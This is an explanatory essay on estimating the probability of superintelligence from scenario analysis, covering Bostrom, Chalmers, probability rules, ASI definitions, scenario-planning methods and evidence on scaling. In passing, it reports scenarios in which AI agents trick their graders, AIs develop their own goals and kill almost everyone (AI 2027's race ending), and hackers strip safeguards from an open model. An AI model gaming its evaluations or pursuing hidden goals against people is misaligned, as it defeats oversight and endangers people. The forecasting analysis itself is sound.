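# Estimating the Probability of Superintelligence from Scenario Analysis

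## The event being estimated and the argument from many routes

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Nobody had announced a superintelligence by December 2026, so forecasters have no past cases to count when estimating how likely one is. Many people instead reason from scenarios, which are descriptions of how events could unfold.

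Some people list routes to superintelligence, such as scaling up current methods or having AI improve AI, and conclude that at least one will probably succeed because there are so many. Others list the steps a single route requires and conclude that at least one step will probably fail. Both groups are combining probabilities, even if they don't write down any numbers. Those probabilities have to refer to a defined event, but people often use the word "superintelligence" for quite different events.

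### Bostrom's five paths

The best-known argument from many routes is in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists the chapter's five routes: artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (copying the workings of a brain into software), biological improvement of human cognition, brain–computer interfaces, and networks and organisations of people. Bostrom thinks AI is fairly likely to be the first route to produce superintelligence, and that brain–computer interfaces look unlikely to produce it at all. He argues that the existence of several routes should raise our confidence that we will eventually reach superintelligence, because if one is blocked, the others remain.

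The word "eventually" is important here because Bostrom puts no date on the result. He also does not combine the five routes into a probability. In a popular article of the same year, The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he wrote that several paths should eventually lead to superintelligence and that nobody knows which will be first. The article does give a 50% chance by 2050, but that figure comes from a survey of AI researchers and refers to machines that can do most human jobs about as well as a typical person. An argument map made for a university seminar, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, gives the book's conclusion as "a serious possibility" of superintelligence within this century. Even this modest conclusion depends on a second premise besides the variety of paths, that intelligent systems can help to build better ones.

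Bostrom counts as superintelligent any intellect that far outperforms humans across nearly all domains, whatever it is made of, so some of his five paths could lead to something other than AI. A population of genetically enhanced people could qualify, as could a sufficiently well-organised network of ordinary people. Someone estimating the chance of superintelligent *AI* therefore cannot use his list unchanged. Bostrom would reply that enhanced scientists would also make faster progress on AI, which is plausible. But then biological enhancement only helps the AI route, and is no longer an alternative if AI turns out to be infeasible.

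### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out a related argument more formally. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

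1. Before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
2. If AI arrives, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. If AI+ arrives, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

Chalmers concludes that, absent defeaters, AI++ will arrive before too long. By "before long" he means within centuries, and by "soon after" he means within decades. He chose these generous periods because many enthusiasts at the time were predicting superintelligence within decades.

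Many routes support the first premise, so it could still hold if any one of them failed. The brain appears to be a machine, so people should in time be able to emulate it. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it too, and faster. Machine learning might succeed even if both of these fail. The only route Chalmers doubts is writing the program directly.

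The second premise is harder to satisfy, because some routes to AI may not lead to more intelligent systems. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce a more intelligent system. He thinks brain emulation may not be extendible, because beyond a certain point, improving an emulation makes it a more faithful copy of the brain but no more intelligent than the original. He answers that emulated researchers, running fast or in large numbers, would help find an extendible method. That may be right, but this route then depends on the additional step of finding such a method.

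Premise three depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes how it could fail. If a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point, however many generations follow. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) argues that both Chalmers's and Bostrom's defences rest on scientifically implausible growth assumptions. A long list of ways to reach human-level AI strengthens premise one but does very little to support premise three, because steeply diminishing returns would stall every route that relies on self-improvement.

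Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and his 2010 paper restricts defeaters to things that prevent intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. He gives disasters, disinclination and active prevention as examples, so a nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision to ban the research. Diminishing returns would make a premise false rather than act as a defeater. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk, complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers would not define his three levels, though the 2010 paper does define them. Pigliucci also took "absent defeaters" to mean absent anything that may get in the way. On that reading the conclusion would be nearly empty, since it would say only that superintelligence will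 come unless something stops it.

Chalmers does not say how likely the defeaters are, and thinks that considerations internal to AI cannot settle the question. So someone who accepts every premise ends up confident that superintelligence will arrive if no defeater intervenes. He offers only one credence, "somewhere over one-half" for human-level AI before 2100. This is his own judgement about the first premise with a deadline added, rather than a result of the argument, and it is not a probability of AI++.

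### Three rules of probability

A conditional probability, written P(A | B), is the probability of A given that B is true. Eli Lifland gave an example in *AI Futures Model* (2025), which describes the model of AI progress used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He considered an "Automated Coder", an AI able to replace the entire coding staff of a company building AGI. Given that such a system exists, he put the chance of ASI at 30% within a year and 60% within three years. These figures don't estimate whether or when an Automated Coder will arrive, so someone could accept both and still think superintelligence very unlikely this century.

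For the probability that *all* of several things happen, multiply, taking each one conditional on those before it. Chalmers's premises have this shape. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that by some date the chance of AI is 0.8, the chance of AI+ given AI is 0.9, and the chance of AI++ given AI+ is 0.5. The chance of getting all the way is

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.36.

Each step looks at least even, and the whole comes out at about one in three.

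For the probability that *at least one* of several things happens, work out the chance that all of them fail and subtract it from 1. Suppose one route has a 0.3 chance of success and another 0.2, and the success of one makes no difference to the chances of the other. Then

1 − (0.7 × 0.8) = 0.44.

If the routes share conditions, such as a supply of chips, the answer changes, and it can fall as low as 0.3.

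Under this rule, adding a route never lowers the probability of reaching superintelligence, and raises it by the chance that the new route succeeds *and* all the others fail. In the example, the second route adds 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.14. If the first route's probability had been 0.95, the second would have added only 0.01. Bostrom's argument should therefore raise the estimate of someone who had considered a single doubtful route, but hardly change that of someone who was already nearly sure. It should not change an estimate that already covered every route on the list, though it is easy to read the list and raise the estimate a second time.

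None of this supplies the input probabilities. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew a tree of events joined by AND and OR, the two operations just described, but deliberately left out the numbers because many of them were so uncertain. The event at the top of their tree is a global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence, which also requires containment to fail and the system to act unsafely. Filling in the numbers would therefore give the probability of that catastrophe, not the probability that ASI arrives.

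### Where to set the bar

Definitions alone can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project points to a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for AGI was either 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Definitions of superintelligence can vary at least as much. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, compares AI with whole organisations of people, while the AI Futures Project uses a sequence of milestones that starts with AI research. The project used two of those milestones in its latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

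| Milestone | Whose definition | What the AI must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | Lifland and colleagues | Be good enough that a company would rather keep only automated researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI Futures Project | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| ASI | AI Futures Project | Lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |
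| ASI | Genewein and colleagues | Outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks |
| ASI | Barrett and Baum | Be significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects |
| AI++ | Chalmers | Be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse |

The SAR bar covers one field. It is also lower than it may look, because it compares machines alone with humans alone, and human researchers might still add something useful to a team of machines. In 2025 the AI Futures Project described the same milestone as making all human researchers obsolete, which sounds like a stricter test. Genewein and colleagues consider a similar test for ASI, under which the system does no better with a large group of humans than without them. They decided against it, partly because that bar could be much higher than the one they adopted.

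Their own standard is already high, and unusually concrete. They imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI must reliably outperform such groups and finish perhaps ten times faster. They limit the technology to that of 2010 because people perform better with better tools, and without some limit the imaginary experts could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem.

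On this scale, a system that works only at expert level across a broad set of tasks falls between AGI and ASI. A single copy of a system that only just qualifies as TED-AI would therefore fall short of Google DeepMind's threshold for ASI. But Genewein and colleagues also allow one ASI to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A million copies of a system that matches top experts in every field might well outperform any human organisation, if they coordinated well. Whether TED-AI and ASI are nearly the same event or two events some years apart depends partly on whether one counts many copies as one system.

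The remaining definitions also have problems. Taken literally, "in all respects" means that Barrett and Baum's ASI would never arrive if people kept up at even one skill, which is presumably why other writers say "virtually all". The AI Futures Project's ASI requires a scale on which one gap in ability can be twice another. Chalmers saw a similar problem in his own argument, since an argument that works on one scale of intelligence may fail on another, such as a logarithmic one.

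Readers who overlook these differences can misread forecasts. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. A week later Mowshowitz (2026), in the newsletter post *Quickly, There’s No Time*, put SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. This is a real disagreement, because both forecasts are about SAR. But Mowshowitz also uses "superintelligence" for a system that can fully automate AI research, which is roughly SAR. A reader who applied Google DeepMind's definition to his "substantial chance" of superintelligence in 2027 would think he was forecasting a far more demanding event.

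### The deadline and the slowdown

Lifland and colleagues ask about 2027, Chalmers asks about the coming centuries, and Bostrom's argument from many paths does not specify a period. The probability of any one event cannot fall as the deadline moves later, so a high estimate from Chalmers need not conflict with a low one for 2027.

The argument from many routes is also weaker when the deadline is earlier. Bostrom adds up the delays in genetic enhancement (research, uptake, then twenty years or more for the children to grow up) and finds little effect on society before the middle of the century. He expects whole brain emulation to need a great deal of further work too. If AI research fails, these routes might still produce superintelligence by 2100, but they add almost nothing to the probability of it by 2028, so the only routes left for that deadline are different ways of building AI.

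Another choice is whether to assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. Lifland and colleagues assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown" in their SAR forecast. In the same post, they call for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier development. This is consistent, because they are forecasting what will happen if people do not follow that recommendation. Their figure is therefore a conditional probability that sets aside active prevention, one of Chalmers's defeaters.

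To get an unconditional figure, estimate the chance with and without a slowdown and weight each by how likely that case is. Suppose superintelligence by some date has a 0.6 chance without a slowdown and a 0.2 chance with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 0.3. (These numbers are invented too.) The overall probability is

(0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.48.

Two forecasters who agree completely about the technology could publish 60% and 48% and appear to disagree. The gap would be wider for someone who thought a slowdown likely, and a slowdown is more plausible than it once was. Mowshowitz treats both voluntary pacing among the AI companies and an outright pause as real possibilities, and notes that either would lengthen the timelines.

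A probability given for one event can easily be misapplied to another, as a forecast by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg shows. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an interview in which Legg gave that forecast. He defined minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. He expected "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including feats such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. Superintelligence comes after full AGI on his scale.

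Legg's 50% is the probability of minimal AGI by 2028, not of superintelligence by any date. Because an ASI would also be a minimal AGI, nobody who accepts the 50% can consistently give ASI by 2028 a higher probability. The figure sets no upper limit on the probability of ASI by later dates. On Legg's timetable, if minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would follow between 2031 and 2034. Estimating the probability of superintelligence from there would also require the probability of ASI by a given date once full AGI exists.

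## How scenarios are built, and whether they can carry probabilities

Forecasts such as Legg's give milestones and dates but leave out most of what happens in between. Scenario writers describe those events, and their method largely determines whether they produce stories, a table of combinations or a set of probabilities.

*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) distinguishes two ways people use the word "scenario". In the narrow sense, a scenario is a story about a possible future, while in the broad sense it is any description of an alternative future, including a row of values in a table. The difference matters for estimating probabilities because a detailed story is much less likely to come true than a loosely described kind of future.

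### Stories built on two uncertainties

The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the 1970s. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), it helped executives stop planning as if the future would resemble the present. Former Shell employees later founded the consultancy Global Business Network and developed a quicker version called intuitive logics. In *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde explain it with an invented mining company that supplies metals for electric-car batteries and wants to know what it will be worth in five years.

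The planning team begins by listing driving forces that could affect the answer, such as electricity prices or the spread of charging stations. It groups causally related forces into clusters and keeps the clusters with the broadest and most critical effects. For each of these, the team chooses two extreme but plausible outcomes, such as electric-car sales of 20 million or 100 million, or an interest rate of −2% or 15%. It then ranks the clusters by how unsure it is which extreme the outcome will be closer to. It crosses the top two in a two-by-two grid and writes a story for each cell, explaining how that world comes about.

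This method uses no probabilities. Shell's planners avoided them because assigning probabilities requires a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and they thought nobody could write such a list for the distant future. The four stories are not a complete list, since a future with 55 million cars and a 4% interest rate would match none of them.

Requiring scenarios to be "plausible" can also exclude a lot. A cautious planning team in 2010 might well have dismissed superintelligence as implausible. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire (2025) modified the procedure and found in a controlled experiment that participants can be made to consider surprising extremes.

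### Listing every combination

Morphological analysis can handle more than two uncertainties. The analyst lists the dimensions along which the future could vary and the possible values of each, then writes out every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. The number of combinations grows very fast as dimensions are added. In a review of AI scenario methods, Convergence Analysis, a research organisation, describes a study by Kilian and colleagues with 14 dimensions and 47 values in total, which makes 15,116,544 combinations. Kilian and colleagues surveyed experts about each dimension and used a computer to find four scenarios that best captured clusters of the answers. Convergence Analysis notes that these scenarios predict the future only as well as the experts do.

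The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, sorted factors by judgement for its 2025 study *Advanced AI: Possible Futures*. It started with 25 and kept nine that mattered for policy and were as causally independent as possible. It turned each into a yes/no question, such as whether AI agents could make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, had agreed to binding limits on AI development.

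Nine yes/no questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. The team removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and sorted the rest into about ten groups. It ruled out an escalating US–China race without automated AI research, since governments would have little reason to race without it. It also ruled out a clear front-runner alongside a narrow American lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. Both definitions could still be met if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone. The team also left out combinations in which powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not misused on a large scale. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy, though it did not consider its absence unlikely.

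So counting the remaining combinations is not a sound way to estimate a probability. Besides applying the rule about the race, the team removed combinations with neither automated AI research nor a reliable way to align very capable AI, on the grounds that alignment matters less there. Before any removals, AI research is automated in 256 of the 512 combinations. Applying only these two rules leaves all 256 of those but only 64 of the others. This raises the share with automated research from 50% to 80%, even though neither rule is based on evidence about whether AI will automate research.

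Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. The team settled on these after a 20-person expert group had commented on drafts. The scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is, and each has two endings. In Plateau, AI companies run short of good data, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them. In early 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times more computing power than any public model has used. In one ending the run disappoints and investors pull out, though people keep using cheap and useful AI. In the other it succeeds, a rival releases a comparable model openly, and hackers remove its safeguards.

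The scenarios include specific numbers. For example, the computing power of the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Takeoff. The team considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it because they wanted policymakers to think about every path and what might lead to it.

### Starting from probabilities

Cross-impact analysis requires probabilities from the start. The analyst gives each event an initial probability and judges how much its occurrence would raise or lower the probability of every other event. In a common version, a computer goes through the events in random order, randomly determines whether each one happens, and adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each combination of events occurs.

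With two events, we can do the calculation by hand, here using invented numbers. Suppose AI has a 0.5 chance of automating most AI research by 2035, and a binding international limit on large training runs has a 0.2 chance of being in force by then. If the limit comes first, the chance of automation falls to 0.2. If automation comes first, governments become alarmed and the chance of a limit rises to 0.4. If the first event doesn't happen, the second keeps its starting probability.

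| Outcome | Automation considered first | Limit considered first | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Automation only | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Limit only | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Neither | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.40 |

The chance of automation has dropped from 0.5 to 0.47, and the chance of a limit has risen from 0.2 to 0.25. The four outcomes are mutually exclusive and their probabilities add up to 1, so they are scenarios, in the broad sense, that carry probabilities.

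Whether the adjustment is right depends on what the starting numbers meant. If the expert who said 0.5 had already allowed for a possible limit, the procedure counts the limit twice. In that case 0.5 should remain the overall figure, and the analyst should work out what it implies for a world without a limit. If the chance of automation is 0.2 in a world with one, the answer is

(0.5 − 0.2 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.575.

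The method also needs many judgements. For ten events, it requires ten starting probabilities and 90 estimates of how one event affects another. These estimates still do not cover effects that arise only when three events coincide.

### One story told in detail

*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario in the narrow sense. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AIs come close to fully automating coding in early 2027. China steals the company's model, and within about a year automated research produces superintelligence. When signs appear that the AIs have their own goals, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company carries on, and the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company takes a few extra months to adopt a safer approach, and its AIs turn out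 to be aligned.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the race ending first, then a more hopeful branch from roughly the same premises.

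Many readers took the title as the authors' central estimate. In November 2025 the authors added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AGI, but that their medians were somewhat later. A median is the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% later or never. Their most likely year is 2027, but their median falls in 2029, and they think there is a 70% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2027.

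Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that the story's date was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by publication, but redating the story would have been a lot of work. The project's numerical forecasts of when superhuman AI would arrive came fairly late in the writing and mostly explained the authors' reasoning. The story and those forecasts therefore aren't independent evidence for the same date.

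A detailed scenario is unlikely to come true in full. If a story has 20 details, each with an 80% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. Some details in *AI 2027* are much less likely than 80%. Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs develop, and said that any specific guess about those goals would be unlikely. Adding one detail with a 15% chance to the 20 would lower the chance of the whole story from about 1% to under 0.2%.

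Choosing the most likely event at every point doesn't produce a likely story either. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extremely strange happens. A writer who always chose the more likely option would leave out every such event, but the chance of at least one over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. The authors tried to include enough strange events to avoid this, but Lifland thinks they probably included too few.

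We can infer almost nothing about the probability of superintelligence from the low probability of the story. The probability of superintelligence is the total over every course of events that includes it, and *AI 2027* describes only one. Without the theft by China, superintelligence might arrive at nearly the same time. A critic who wants to lower the overall estimate has to challenge something that most of the fast routes share, such as the assumption that AI can take over AI research. Kokotajlo, announcing the story for the AI Futures Project, hoped only that it would "rhyme with reality" enough to help people prepare.

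Writing such a story can still change an estimate, because the writers have to work out what each event would require. Lifland and his co-authors tried for some time to write a good ending in which solving alignment took a slowdown of more than two or three months. Every version that they considered seemed unrealistic, because it required geopolitical conditions they did not believe in. This is some evidence that a long slowdown is unlikely, though it may partly reflect the limits of what a handful of people could imagine in 2024 and 2025. Someone who thinks a long slowdown is realistic can now dispute their specific judgment about those conditions.

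### The climate dispute

Climate researchers had already argued about whether scenarios should have probabilities. In 2000 the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, set out 40 scenarios of greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century. The writing team started from four storylines about society and technology and used six computer models to turn them into numbers. One of the main scenarios ends the century with annual emissions of about 5 billion tonnes of carbon, another with about 30 billion. The report describes every scenario family as "equally sound" and gives none of them a probability, but the organisers denied that this meant they were equally likely.

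*What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (Schneider, 2001) argued in *Nature* that we must first assess how likely warming is. Two months later, *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (Grubler and Nakicenovic, 2001) replied in the same journal that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and not try to guess which is most likely. Nakicenovic had led the work on the emissions scenarios.

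People on Schneider's side point out that decisions often depend on probabilities. Someone planning a sea wall would want to know whether the worst scenario has a one-in-three or a one-in-a-thousand chance. If scenario writers don't provide probabilities, readers make up their own. Many users of the IPCC's scenarios did this by counting the scenarios or treating every value in the range as equally likely, although the writers were better placed to judge.

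M. Granger Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and David Keith criticised scenarios without probabilities in 2008. They argued that a detailed storyline makes other ways of reaching the same outcome harder to imagine, and so leaves people overconfident. Schoemaker, who has run experiments with scenarios, is more optimistic and suggests that the appeal of a good story can be used to counteract overconfidence. *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, a later talk by Morgan, showed how badly past energy forecasts had done. Morgan also made a point that clears up part of the dispute. One can give a probability to a range of paths, such as all those that end between two levels of emissions, but a single exact path has essentially no probability.

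Opponents reply that nobody can say where the region ends in a rich social scenario. If a story describes a world of "high globalisation", it is unclear which other worlds are similar enough to count. They also doubt that anyone can know such probabilities. Derbyshire and colleagues quote the economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote "We simply do not know" in 1937 about matters such as the prospect of a European war or the obsolescence of a new invention.

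Derbyshire and colleagues also object that a probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it, and borrow an example about tennis. Miss Julie knows two players well and expects a close match, so she gives each a 50% chance. For another match, she knows only that one player is a professional and the other an amateur, but not which is which, so she again gives each 50%. Learning which player is the professional would make her nearly certain who will win the second match, but one more fact about the first match would probably hardly change her estimate. They propose that scenario planners rank uncertainties by the amount of evidence available, without using probabilities.

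Another objection is that decision-makers may not need probabilities in practice if they can choose a policy that does acceptably well in every serious scenario. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert were still rejecting probabilities for climate risk nearly two decades later, in *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020). Morgan himself accepts part of the practical objection. He advises starting from the decision and making a prediction only if a different prediction would change it.

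### Which reasons apply to superintelligence

Unclear boundaries are less of a problem for superintelligence. Estimating the chance of superintelligence by 2035 requires only two regions, the futures where it has arrived by then and the futures where it hasn't. If superintelligence is clearly defined, these regions cover every future and don't overlap, which also answers Shell's objection for this one question. The problem returns if the estimate is built out of scenarios like those of the Centre for Future Generations. The Centre says that its two axes are not precisely defined and that each scenario's position on them is approximate, so its scenarios cannot be given exact probabilities as they stand.

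Probabilities are easier to assign when scenarios differ along a single dimension. appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) has three projections for the next 36 months that differ only in how fast AI capabilities advance, and it gives the slowest, Plateau, a 5% chance. The Centre also has a scenario called Plateau, and splitting the probability equally among its five scenarios would give that one 20%. The two Plateaus are defined differently, but the contrast shows how arbitrary it can be to derive probabilities from the number of scenarios. The misreading of *AI 2027* suggests that people will draw unsupported conclusions about probability unless scenario writers state their own probabilities prominently.

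Keynes's doubts apply to superintelligence because it would be a new invention. But declining to give a number doesn't remove the uncertainty. Someone who can't choose between 10% and 60% can say so, which is more informative than saying nothing. The tennis example is also a good reason to report how much evidence supports an estimate, since a 50% based on ignorance should change a lot when good evidence arrives.

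Another objection is that publishing a probability can change the outcome. This seems a minor worry for global emissions, because any one forecast has little influence on how much fuel billions of people burn. But far fewer people decide how fast frontier AI advances, and some of them read these forecasts. A frightening estimate might help bring about a slowdown, and an estimate of a close race might make companies hurry. Forecasters can partly address this by stating their policy assumptions, as Lifland and colleagues did when they assumed no deliberate slowdown.

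Someone who accepts all this can still use scenarios in an estimate by treating each one as a region. Suppose they give a plateau a probability of 0.3, gradual progress 0.4, a rapid takeoff 0.2, and everything else 0.1. They put the chance of superintelligence by 2035 at 0.02 in a plateau, 0.3 under gradual progress, 0.9 in a takeoff and 0.3 in the remaining futures. With these invented numbers, the overall probability is

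(0.3 × 0.02) + (0.4 × 0.3) + (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.3) = 0.336.

More than half of the total comes from the takeoff region, so the estimate depends heavily on the 0.2 assigned to it. A well-written takeoff story can make that figure feel too low without giving any reason to raise it.

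## Listing the routes to superintelligence

Regions such as "plateau" and "takeoff" divide the future by how fast AI improves, but anyone who argues that many routes lead to superintelligence has to divide it by what causes the improvement. Writers have listed these causes several times, but they disagree about what to include.

### Three lists

In 2014, Bostrom listed five paths to superintelligence, ranging from AI and brain emulation to networks and organisations of people. Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) covers only digital minds and lists advantages that could help them surpass humans, including faster hardware, self-improvement and easier cooperation.

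In a later survey with Roman Yampolskiy, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala described three ways in which AI could pass human level quickly. In a "hardware overhang", chips have advanced further than software, so whoever writes the first AGI can immediately run it very fast or in many copies. In a "speed explosion", AIs design faster chips, which let them think faster and design the next chips sooner. In an "intelligence explosion", AIs improve their own algorithms and so become better at improving them.

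The Google DeepMind report by Genewein and colleagues starts from a world that already has AGI and lists four pathways from there to ASI: scaling up, new paradigms, large collectives of agents, and recursive improvement. The list omits most of Bostrom's paths. Three of the four pathways fall under his single entry for AI, and the fourth, collectives of agents, resembles his networks and organisations with AIs in place of people. Sotala's hardware overhang is a sudden form of scaling, and both of his explosions are kinds of recursive improvement.

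Bostrom's judgement that AI would probably reach superintelligence first still looks right in 2026. Genetic enhancement still faces the generation-long delay he described. Brain emulation is also far off. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and emulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram.

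The AI entry in Bostrom's list of routes has held up partly because it was so broad. A more specific entry might well have been wrong, because AI researchers surveyed in 2012–13 picked cognitive science more often than neural networks as a likely contributor to human-level AI. But a broad entry doesn't help much in estimating probabilities, because it covers nearly everything forecasters now argue about.

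### Scaling up

Scaling means training larger models on more data with more computing power, and letting them compute for longer on each problem. Genewein and colleagues measure it by "effective compute", which counts a more efficient algorithm as extra hardware. They multiply yearly growth factors of 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on chips and 3 for algorithms, and round the product, 11.25, down to 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

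Nobody knows how much more capable AI would become if effective compute grew tenfold a year. If each further step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, AI would advance one step a year. If ability grows in proportion to effective compute, ability would also grow tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues think either is possible, or anything in between. They also point out that a developer could use the extra compute to run more AGIs, and run them faster. They find it hard to see how billions of AGIs running at many times today's speed could fall short of ASI.

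The main obstacles they name for this route are data and money. Developers may run out of new high-quality text later this decade, and models that train naively on their own output stop improving or get worse. One remedy is to have a model use extra computing time to improve its answers, then train the next model on the results. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, mastered chess in a similar way. Investors also have to keep paying for larger training runs, and slow connections between chips may waste some of the computing power they buy.

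A small experiment suggests that the amount of text is only part of the data problem. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired each year's published training recipe with every year's public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If frontier models behave the same way, developers may be able to get past the data wall for some time by selecting and cleaning text better. It is far from certain that they do, because the training runs in the experiment were tiny by frontier standards. Progress would then also depend heavily on data continuing to improve.

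The most striking evidence on scaling from 2026 concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is. A perplexity of 4 means that, on average, the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations. The logarithm of perplexity is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* and argued that tracking them is key to understanding progress in AI, because other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining creates (Pachocki, 2026).

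METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the 13 models in Pachocki's data, which OpenAI had tested on unseen text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by 2% a year in the first period and 14% a year in the second. Simple scaling laws predict a slowdown instead, because under them each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

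This is good evidence that pretraining had not stalled, contrary to what many people suspected in 2024 and 2025. It is much less clear whether the new pace will last. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power took effect together. That would be a one-off gain, a small version of Sotala's hardware overhang. Averaged over the whole period from late 2022 to November 2026, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year. If gw's explanation is right, the future rate should be closer to that average, which is still about twice the old rate.

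The break may also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worries about this. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that the test set is small and that partway through the series OpenAI changed how its models split text into pieces.

Even if the break is real, scaling may not have caused it. A lower loss can come from more computing power, better data or better algorithms, and AI systems may have helped to find the algorithms. The curve could therefore count as evidence for three of Google DeepMind's four routes.

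### New paradigms

Today's developers pretrain a large neural network on human text, refine it with further training and then mostly freeze it. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that this method won't reach even human-level AGI without additions. They distinguish evolutions, which add to the method, from paradigm shifts, which replace its core. Longer memory or the ability to keep learning after release would be an evolution. A new architecture, a new way of training or chips that work more like neurons could bring a paradigm shift.

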